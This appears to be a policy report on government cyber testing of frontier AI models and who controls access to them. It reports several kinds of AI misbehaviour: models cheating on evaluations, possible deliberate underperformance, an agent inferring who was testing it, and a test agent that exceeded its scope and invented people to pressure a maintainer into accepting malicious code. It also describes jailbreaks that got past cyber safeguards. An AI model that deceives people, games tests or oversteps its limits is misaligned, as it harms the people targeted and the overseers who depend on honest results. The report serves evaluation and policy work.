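| Written reasoning | The model failed because it lacked the skill. Without the reasoning, a faulty tool could explain the failures just as well. |
| Version for customers | Skilled testers could not get past the safeguards in two days. |
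| Ordinary account after release | Customers are using the same model that the body tested. |
| Internal results and interviews | Norrmark's own testers did not get further than the public body's. |

The testers still have to take Norrmark's word that the safeguards-off version is otherwise the same model as the one on sale. They could check this more closely with access to the training records.

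They also did no fine-tuning and saw none of the model's internals, so they cannot say what a thief could achieve by retraining it, and a model that deliberately did badly without mentioning it in its reasoning might have fooled them. If they had two more weeks, they should probably start with fine-tuning, because companies have allowed it before and it can uncover abilities that prompting misses.

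## What have government cyber tests found, and how far can they be trusted?

Norrmark's imaginary model failed in all 60 attempts to take over a network, but the real models that UK AISI tested in 2026 often succeeded. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview took over a small, weakly protected network in three of ten attempts. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over a much better protected network in all twelve attempts. These results are strong evidence that offensive cyber capability is growing fast, but weaker evidence about attacks on real companies, mainly because nobody was defending the simulated networks.

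### How testers build a hacking test

UK AISI's simplest tasks test one skill at a time. The model gets a program or website with a weakness, and has to exploit the weakness to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a suite of 96 such tasks. The easiest suit a data analyst who knows little about security, and the hardest typically need more than ten years' experience. Scoring is easy because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. It usually gets five attempts at each task, and its score is the share that succeed.

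A model could do well on these puzzles and still be bad at real hacking. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, criticised them for being too simple and unrealistic, and for leaving out most of the monitoring that defenders use. A real break-in also takes dozens of steps across many machines, and an early mistake can ruin the rest.

For that reason, UK AISI also builds cyber ranges, in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack route, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. The testers count both complete takeovers and the steps the model finishes, so they can learn from failed runs.

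The testers also decide how much computing to pay for, measured in tokens. They usually allow 2.5 million tokens for an attempt at a single-skill task and 100 million for a run on a range. A full run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Mythos Preview solved expert-level puzzles 73% of the time, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step test, and it averaged 22 steps over ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

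The model failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about how well it would attack the equipment itself.

Anthropic then gave the institute a later version of Mythos Preview. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The first version of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each completed The Last Ones in three of ten.

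Ten attempts are too few to rank models this close together. If two models each had a 45% chance of success per attempt, their totals would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The more important finding may be that Cooling Tower was beaten for the first time without the release of a new model. A regulator that tested only the April version would have been underestimating Mythos Preview within weeks.

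### How fast the ability is growing

To compare models over several years, UK AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each single-skill task. It then works out the length of the longest tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. At the first rate the time horizon would grow almost threefold in a year, and at the second almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. The institute did not know whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

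The institute timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and had experts guess how long the rest would take. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tests cannot show how much longer than 12 hours a task must be before the model starts to fail.

The direction of the trend is much more certain than its exact rate. The February estimate of the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. Data from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering, imply a doubling every 4.2 months. Either trend could change, and UK AISI does not present its own as a forecast.

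### Chinese models and the American tests

UK AISI has also tested Chinese open-weight models. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the single-skill tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the single-skill tasks but did worse on The Last Ones, though a full run cost only $1.19. The institute estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

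In July UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that it had weaker cyber capabilities than the leading American closed-weight models, according to UK AISI's blog. CAISI had reached a similar conclusion about DeepSeek's models in September 2025. CAISI's findings help in judging how soon dangerous abilities will spread, but Europeans can learn little from them about Mythos or GPT-6 Astra. Because CAISI no longer publishes its research and ENISA has not published any results, almost all the detailed public evidence from governments about the strongest models is British.

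### Zero Energy

UK AISI's most striking result, published on 1 December 2026, came from a new range called Zero Energy. UK AISI spent five months building it with the American security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, helped to review the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive research and whose network has separate corporate, management and research sections. It uses many of the protections that security experts recommend, including encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that automatically detects attacks on individual machines.

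The designers of the earlier ranges planted weaknesses for models to find. Zero Energy has "no deliberately planted route to compromise", according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), so the testers did not know in advance whether there was a way in. The models started without a password for any of the company's accounts and had to gain administrative control of the research section.

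GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes the missing run to an unrelated infrastructure problem. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

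Chance does not plausibly explain GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve straight wins on this range, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would win twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time. The models also designed experiments to test their ideas about the network, and built or repaired their own tools rather than only running existing hacking programs. UK AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges.

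However, an error in the range's router settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outer machines, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The institute disclosed the error and did not treat it as invalidating the result. This seems reasonable, because the models still had to defeat the protections inside the network. But the test is better evidence about an attacker who already has a foothold, such as a stolen laptop, than about one who starts from the internet. Repeating the test with the router fixed would show how much the error helped the models.

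### Would defenders have stopped the models?

Zero Energy had automatic protection but no security team and no AI system responding to attacks. At a well-run bank, someone might notice strange activity in the third hour and disconnect the affected machine. A model that needs 15 hours would then have to start again while the defenders looked for it.

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests now need active defenders. Including them makes a test harder to build and more expensive, and the result then depends partly on the defenders' skill. UK AISI accepted the criticism early, saying in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system and promising cyber ranges with monitoring and real-time responses. Zero Energy fulfils part of that promise.

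There is some evidence that defenders would make a difference. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, reports that the model succeeded in 52% of tasks that measured how well it avoids detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet it had improved at finding and exploiting flaws, and it succeeded in every task that simulated a network attack. It may therefore be much better at breaking in than at staying hidden. However, many small companies have nobody watching the network at night, and an attacker who can pay $168 per attempt can target many companies.

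Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This appears to contradict UK AISI's finding that the same model took over a hardened network every time it finished a run. The most likely explanation is that the two organisations mean different things by "hardened". Zero Energy ran without the security updates issued from September 2026 onwards, and without an important Windows protection, because that protection did not work well on the simulated machines. The two results are compatible if GPT-6 Astra can beat good ordinary security but not the best available.

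OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them. The second is that it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. UK AISI said its results support the Critical rating for both Astra models. The results fit the second condition quite well, but Zero Energy was not designed to test the first.

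### The effect of safeguards

UK AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so its results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. OpenAI's tests give some idea of the difference the safeguards make. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because an attacker needs many answers to get through a network, frequent refusals are a bigger obstacle than the percentage suggests. But the attacker can keep rewording a request until the company closes the account.

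The results without safeguards matter most if someone steals the weights, or when an open-weight model catches up. Of the two Chinese models, UK AISI mentions refusals only by DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally declined a task but usually did it when the testers tried again. If the lag of four to seven months held, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6 Astra would appear between January and April 2027. The institute does not know whether open-weight models can match the sudden improvement that began with Mythos Preview, so it warns that the lag may not hold.

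### Simulated and real networks

Zero Energy is a small network that runs entirely on the company's own premises, while most organisations rely on cloud services. It also has no employees and none of the forgotten old machines found in real offices. Adding cloud services could make the network harder or easier to attack, but adding employees and old machines would probably make it easier, because attackers often get in by deceiving someone or finding a computer that nobody has updated.

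UK AISI has also tried models on a more realistic target, a staging copy of its own research platform. The institute reported that its staff used several frontier models over two weeks to search for badly configured settings, and that they found and fixed several real problems. This shows that the skills carry over to software that nobody designed as a test, but not that a model could have taken over the platform, since experienced engineers were directing the search.

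Irregular tests models against real products. Its *FrontierCyber* describes a model that combined several flaws in a mobile device to reach private information. Irregular has begun reporting its findings to the manufacturers. Such tests are more realistic than tests on a cyber range but harder to repeat, because the target changes once the manufacturer fixes the flaw.

Evidence from actual attacks was slow to appear. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos, noted sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos in many tests, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

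By November, however, the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Most of the attackers seem to have combined freely available hacking programs with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Artex, the best-known of these programs, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission itself. But the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses involved were new.

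No one has yet reported criminals doing what the Astra models did in Zero Energy. The sceptics' argument is weaker than it looks, though, because GPT-5.5 had safeguards and Anthropic had restricted Mythos to chosen users. Those precautions may be why there has been no catastrophe.

### Models that cheat or recognise the test

A model can score highly without the skill a task is meant to measure, for example by looking up the answer online. In July UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Evaluators can catch cheating by reading what the model did as well as its final score, and UK AISI has released a tool, Transect, that helps them do this for very long attempts. Cheating is harder to define in a range with no planned route, because a hacker is supposed to find ways in that the designers overlooked. The router error in Zero Energy counts as a fault in the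 test only because UK AISI was trying to imitate a network without that error.

A model that recognises a test might also hold back deliberately, and it may not need much information to recognise one. In April UK AISI reported that an AI agent in a closed test environment had worked out the institute's name, inferred who was operating it, and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research. The institute has compared ten methods for detecting deliberate underperformance. The possibility of holding back casts doubt on a model's failures much more than on its successes. The Astra models clearly did not hold back enough to fail, but nobody can be completely sure that GPT-5.6 Sol was trying its best.

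A model could also behave more recklessly because it thinks the test is fictional. UK AISI had to consider this possibility in July, when some of its test agents acted against real people. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions outside the test's scope, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real harm.

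The institute could not determine when the agent understood that its targets were real. In some runs, faulty instructions had led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution, but it also broke the limits in runs with correct instructions. The incident is therefore good evidence that the model could deceive people over a long period, but much weaker evidence of how often it would in ordinary use.

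UK AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October it had tightened limits on the agents' internet access, added live monitoring and reviewed how it designs tests, and it was resuming most of the work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The new limits make tests safer but could make them less realistic, because criminals can use the whole internet.

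### Computing budgets and beaten ranges

A cap on computing can make a capable model look weak. UK AISI reports that when it and Irregular raised their limits, the newer models kept improving, and about 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only with the larger budgets. The median successful run on Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens. The institute's cap for single-skill tasks is 2.5 million, about 3% of that, and under it the model might have had zero successes out of twelve.

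UK AISI keeps the low cap because it makes old and new models comparable, and because without it the best models succeed too often for the institute to calculate a time horizon. But newer models gain more from extra computing, so a fixed cap also affects how fast progress appears. The institute says its capped scores understate what models can do. A regulator deciding whether a model is dangerous would need the uncapped result, or at least one with a budget a criminal group could afford.

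The tests also soon become too easy. Models had solved both The Last Ones and Cooling Tower by the late spring, and Zero Energy was solved the first time the institute used it. When two models both succeed every time, the success rate no longer shows which is more dangerous. Time and cost still can, and by those measures GPT-6.2 Astra was well ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Five months of work on Zero Energy did not produce a range that the next models failed, so the obvious solution of building harder ranges may not be enough.

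Finally, all these tests measure models working alone. UK AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker, and it expects that human guidance, better tools or a larger budget could produce stronger results. This limitation suggests that the tests understate the danger, whereas several of the doubts about Zero Energy suggest that it overstated the danger.

### Have the tests changed any decisions?

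Government tests have led AI companies to change some safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI said it had fixed two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, within one business day of CAISI reporting them. Anthropic said at the same time that it had restructured some of its safeguards after government testers found a general way past them. Both accounts come from the companies, but they describe specific problems and repairs.

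The evidence for newer models is vaguer. OpenAI says people inside and outside the company tried to jailbreak GPT-6 Astra, and that it then addressed the weaknesses they found. It does not name the outside testers in its account of that work, so they could have been government testers, private ones or both.

No public case clearly shows that a British or American government test stopped or delayed a company's release. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its own findings, and UK AISI published its assessment afterwards. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI concluded from its own early tests that it could not rule out a Critical rating. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released the model with a Critical rating within about a week. The test may have given OpenAI more confidence in the rating, but neither OpenAI nor UK AISI has said that it affected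 the launch.

UK AISI's pause was still in force when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so the institute probably could not run its most dangerous cyber tests on that model just before the release. Customers had been using GPT-6 Astra for almost three months when the Zero Energy results came out.

Companies and government testers keep much of their work confidential, so a test could have delayed a release without the public knowing. Mythos 5 was tested before the US government lifted its June order on it, but the government itself had restricted the model.

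The tests have had a clearer effect on official advice. On 1 December the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) and told organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack.

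## How do Britain and the United States get access?

UK AISI could test GPT-6.2 Astra because OpenAI agreed. Neither Britain nor the US federal government has a law that requires companies to submit models for government testing. Both rely mainly on voluntary agreements, which have so far given them access to more models than the EU has had, and earlier. But a company can release a model without a government test and without penalty.

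### Britain's institute

The British system goes back to November 2023, when Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. A group of governments and leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, agreed there that governments should play a part in testing new models before release. Britain set up the AI Safety Institute to carry out its share of the testing. The EU supported the same plan, so the summit alone doesn't explain why Britain has since had better access.

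The AI Security Institute, as it has been called since 2025, started quickly. By February 2024 it had added 23 researchers in about four months, hired leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, and begun testing models before release. It says it now has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion.

Some of the staff used to work for the companies whose models they test. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) mentions former OpenAI and Google employees, and describes four experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. When it refused, they attacked it with their own algorithm.

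People also move from government to AI companies. Chris Canal runs EquiStamp, a firm that evaluates AI models, and has worked with the British government and the EU. In Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom*, he said that several times, people he worked with on the British government side had given two weeks' notice or less and left for "a great position at OpenAI". Because people move in both directions, each side knows how the other works, but a tester could also be reluctant to embarrass a future employer.

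The AI Security Institute has close links to the security services. Its interim director in early 2026, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Other staff come from the national security community, and the NCSC, part of GCHQ, helped review the design of Zero Energy.

The institute publishes a lot for a body with such links. It has released assessments of named models, an account of what its own test agents did to real people in July, and briefings on method. In one briefing, it warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell how much the institute leaves out, or how much the companies influence what it omits.

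### When a company declines

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving UK AISI access, and faced no public consequences. It isn't known whether the institute had asked for access.

If a company declines, the institute can wait for the release and open an ordinary account. That account would let it attack the safeguards but not measure the model's full hacking ability, and the institute could not open one for a restricted model like Mythos. It can download open-weight models without asking anyone.

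Companies that cooperate get skilled testing and some credibility, and cooperation may help them avoid a law. In August the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The possibility of a law gives the institute some leverage, but only while companies think the government might pass one.

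### The American testing centre

CAISI made its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, under President Biden. It later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI made their agreements in May 2026. NIST reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

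The agreements cover testing before and after release as well as joint research. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI can therefore draw on intelligence officers' knowledge of real attacks, and the agreements support testing in classified environments. The full terms do not appear to be public, so it is unclear how much notice a company must give of a new model or whether it can withdraw.

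CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. Raman was still doing both jobs in November.

By then the centre's independence was also in doubt. In an Associated Press report that ABC News published on 8 November, two former officials said the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Congress had been asking since August why CAISI no longer published its reports.

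The centre needs the money. At the price Brundage and colleagues estimate for a first-level audit, its whole annual budget would pay for between 16 and 33 audits and leave nothing for research. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more funding and support.

### The June order and the unpublished framework

In May NIST described CAISI as the industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing. Less than a month later, on 2 June, President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) required several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. It gave the most important decision, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of the British intelligence agency GCHQ.

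The order also told the agencies to design a voluntary framework for access. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, let the government examine it for up to 30 days, and then help choose the "trusted partners" that get it early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, which may itself come well before any public release. If the order had existed in the spring, the government could have examined Mythos Preview before the first Glasswing members got it.

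BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft, which the White House rejected in May, allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14. Thirty days is about 21 working days, roughly what the EU's Code of Practice describes as appropriate for most outside evaluations.

The administration presented the framework to leading AI companies at the White House on 4 August, and those present agreed to it. It did not publish the framework, so outsiders know about it mainly from leaks and from people like the source quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, but the source said that neither term had a clear definition. Officials from several agencies review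 the models. They want models that are nearly ready to launch, which makes the results more relevant to the released version but leaves less time to fix a serious problem.

During the review, the model reportedly stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes "employees" to mean the company's own staff. If she is right, the American framework restricts internal use of an unreleased model more clearly than the AI Act does, at least for 30 days and for companies that volunteer.

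Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. A source told Axios before the August meeting that OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted the same treatment for open and closed models. Nolan points out that the framework therefore leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most. This may not affect testing much, because Chinese developers would be unlikely to send unreleased models to the NSA anyway, and CAISI can download the released ones. Smaller American developers complain that customers may prefer closed models that look government-approved.

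People who otherwise want different things criticised the framework's secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a non-profit that favours enforceable rules, compared the framework to a rulebook that only the companies can read. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president in September to publish the framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worried about too much regulation, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, wanted a civilian agency in charge.

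There is a good case for keeping the benchmark questions secret, but it is much less clear why the public can't know which kinds of model the framework covers or how long a review lasts.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred term for all artificial intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, did not sign it.

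The Accord's four layers are technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by the company's board, according to Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said boards would independently review the auditors' reports and called the Accord "a start", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

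None of these layers gives the government access to a model. The company hires the auditor, and the auditor's report goes to the company's board. Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI assurance, asked who would audit the auditors (*Schellman CEO*, 2026). She has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair because an auditor that depends on six large customers has reason to keep them happy.

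The Accord originally had no deadlines. The White House published some on 3 December, after the companies met with its Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported on 6 December that the pledges remained voluntary and that the auditors had no deadline for finishing their work.

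A company that hires its auditor on the last permitted day will have a month before the board meets. Even a first-level audit can take longer than that, so the first board committees may have no completed audit to discuss.

### What is binding in the United States

The June order gave federal agencies instructions and deadlines, but it rules out using its framework to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models. The Accord is only "morally binding". A company that falsely told customers it had passed an audit might face a case under consumer protection law, but one that never hired an auditor would only be breaking a promise. CAISI's agreements may contain enforceable terms, most likely on confidentiality, but the public cannot check.

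A voluntary review can still become hard to refuse. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warns that companies which stay out may face informal pressure as their competitors join, and that foreign developers may have trouble at home if they send models to an American intelligence agency. Norrmark, the fictional Canadian company, might lose American customers to rivals that had joined if it refused the NSA, but the Canadian government might object if it agreed.

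The US government also has powers outside these arrangements, as it showed in June when it barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5.

### The three systems compared

| | EU | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | AI Act, which is binding. ENISA's access is voluntary. | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements with CAISI, and a voluntary framework under the June order |
| Access before release | No general right. Whether the AI Act's powers cover unreleased models is disputed. | Often, if the company agrees | Often, if the company agrees; up to 30 days under the framework |
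| Depth of access | As much as the company's own employees have, if the evaluation justifies it | Versions without safeguards, and details of the filters | Versions with reduced or no safeguards, including in classified environments |
| Who tests | The AI Office or experts appointed by the Commission; ENISA for defence | UK AISI | CAISI and other agencies. The NSA's director decides which models the framework covers. |
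| Sanction for refusal | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None | None under the agreements or the framework |
| Publication | No test results from ENISA by early December | Detailed results for named models | CAISI has stopped publishing, and the framework is secret |

The EU column mostly describes powers that the Commission had not yet used by early December, while the British and American columns mostly describe what testers already do. An AI Office evaluation might be slower and shallower than the law allows. The British and American arrangements could change quickly, because they are voluntary and a company or a new government can end them without changing any law.

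### Why did Britain get Mythos first?

Anthropic has not explained why Britain has access. Outsiders have suggested several possible reasons: technical skill, trust, security clearance, the institute's lack of power to fine companies, and Britain's alliance with Washington.

UK AISI was clearly better prepared to test the model. Unlike the AI Office, it had been testing unreleased models for two years and already had cyber ranges to run Mythos on. This is good evidence that Britain could make better use of the model, but not that Anthropic chose Britain for that reason. The institute did not get early access to Mythos 5.1, so skill alone was evidently not enough.

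Anthropic and the institute also had a working relationship. Anthropic and OpenAI both support the institute's Alignment Project, which funds research into making AI systems do what people intend, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Experience of working together may have mattered more than trust. Anthropic and the institute had tested models together before and knew what terms each could accept, whereas Anthropic and ENISA still had to settle conditions after the offer.

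Security clearance explains less of the difference in access. The EU's need to set up its own safeguards probably delayed ENISA's access over the summer, but Germany's BSI, which is used to handling secrets, had no access in April either.

A preference for testers that couldn't fine Anthropic would not explain why ENISA and the BSI went without access, since neither can fine a provider under the AI Act. The AI Office couldn't fine Anthropic in April either, though the company might have worried about what the office would do with its findings after 2 August. OpenAI was nevertheless willing to offer its own model to the AI Office in May. The explanation fits Anthropic's later choice better, because its eventual offer to the EU went to ENISA and not to the regulator.

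The evidence that the US government influenced who got access is mostly timing and unnamed sources. Schaefer reported in May that the US government opposed wider access. UK AISI was using Mythos 5 in July, about two months before the Commission confirmed ENISA's access. Techzine says the model was available at the time only to approved American organisations. If that is right, somebody made an exception for Britain. Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners, and UK AISI and CAISI were testing Kimi K3 together that month. However, no official has confirmed that the US government approved Britain's access or delayed the EU's. Close ties to the US government did not guarantee access either, since its own Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reportedly had none in April.

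Skill and an established working relationship therefore seem to best explain what happened in April. American influence more plausibly explains why the EU's wait lasted until September.

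## Who controls access when national security is invoked?

The US showed its control over access most clearly on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models. The order stood for 18 days and delayed ENISA's access to Mythos. Even if the Commission's powers under the AI Act had already been in force, they could not have prevented the order, because they apply to companies, not to the governments that control their exports. The Commission's powers are also limited inside the EU, because the treaties leave national security to the member states.

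### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days earlier. The two share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

The order was a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

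The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

### What each side said

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. An official gave Axios a more immediate reason: another company had told the government it could jailbreak Mythos, and Anthropic had not paused the release when the government asked. The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, which might take a few weeks.

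That last reason amounts to giving American defenders a head start, so it would apply even if nobody had found a jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, American organisations would have kept access to the models while European ones lost it.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government gave the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It argues that if every such finding led to a recall, no company could release a new frontier model. It still says governments should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

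Anthropic later explained that the jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and all eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit could write it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

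Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the claim is specific enough for others to check. If it is right, the order could not have kept this ability from Chinese military intelligence, because a Chinese model already had it. The government may still have had a reasonable worry. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 behind safeguards, so a workaround that gets past the safeguards for easy flaws might, with more work, get past them for hard ones. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the workaround had unlocked the model's full hacking abilities, which Anthropic's account contradicts. The Commerce Department does not appear to have published technical evidence that would settle the matter.

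The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic reacted. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had been reckless and had not taken the concerns seriously. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes.

Some observers suspected a political motive. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. That dispute may have made officials less patient, but the Amazon report shows that they did not invent the jailbreak.

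### How the ban ended

On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fable 5 remained under the ban.

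Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and these then go to an older model. Anthropic says CAISI tested the safeguards before and after this change and considered both versions extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the original safeguards justified a worldwide ban, but CAISI does not seem to have published its view.

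Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the models would reach the wrong users. Anthropic had also promised, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them, according to DW.

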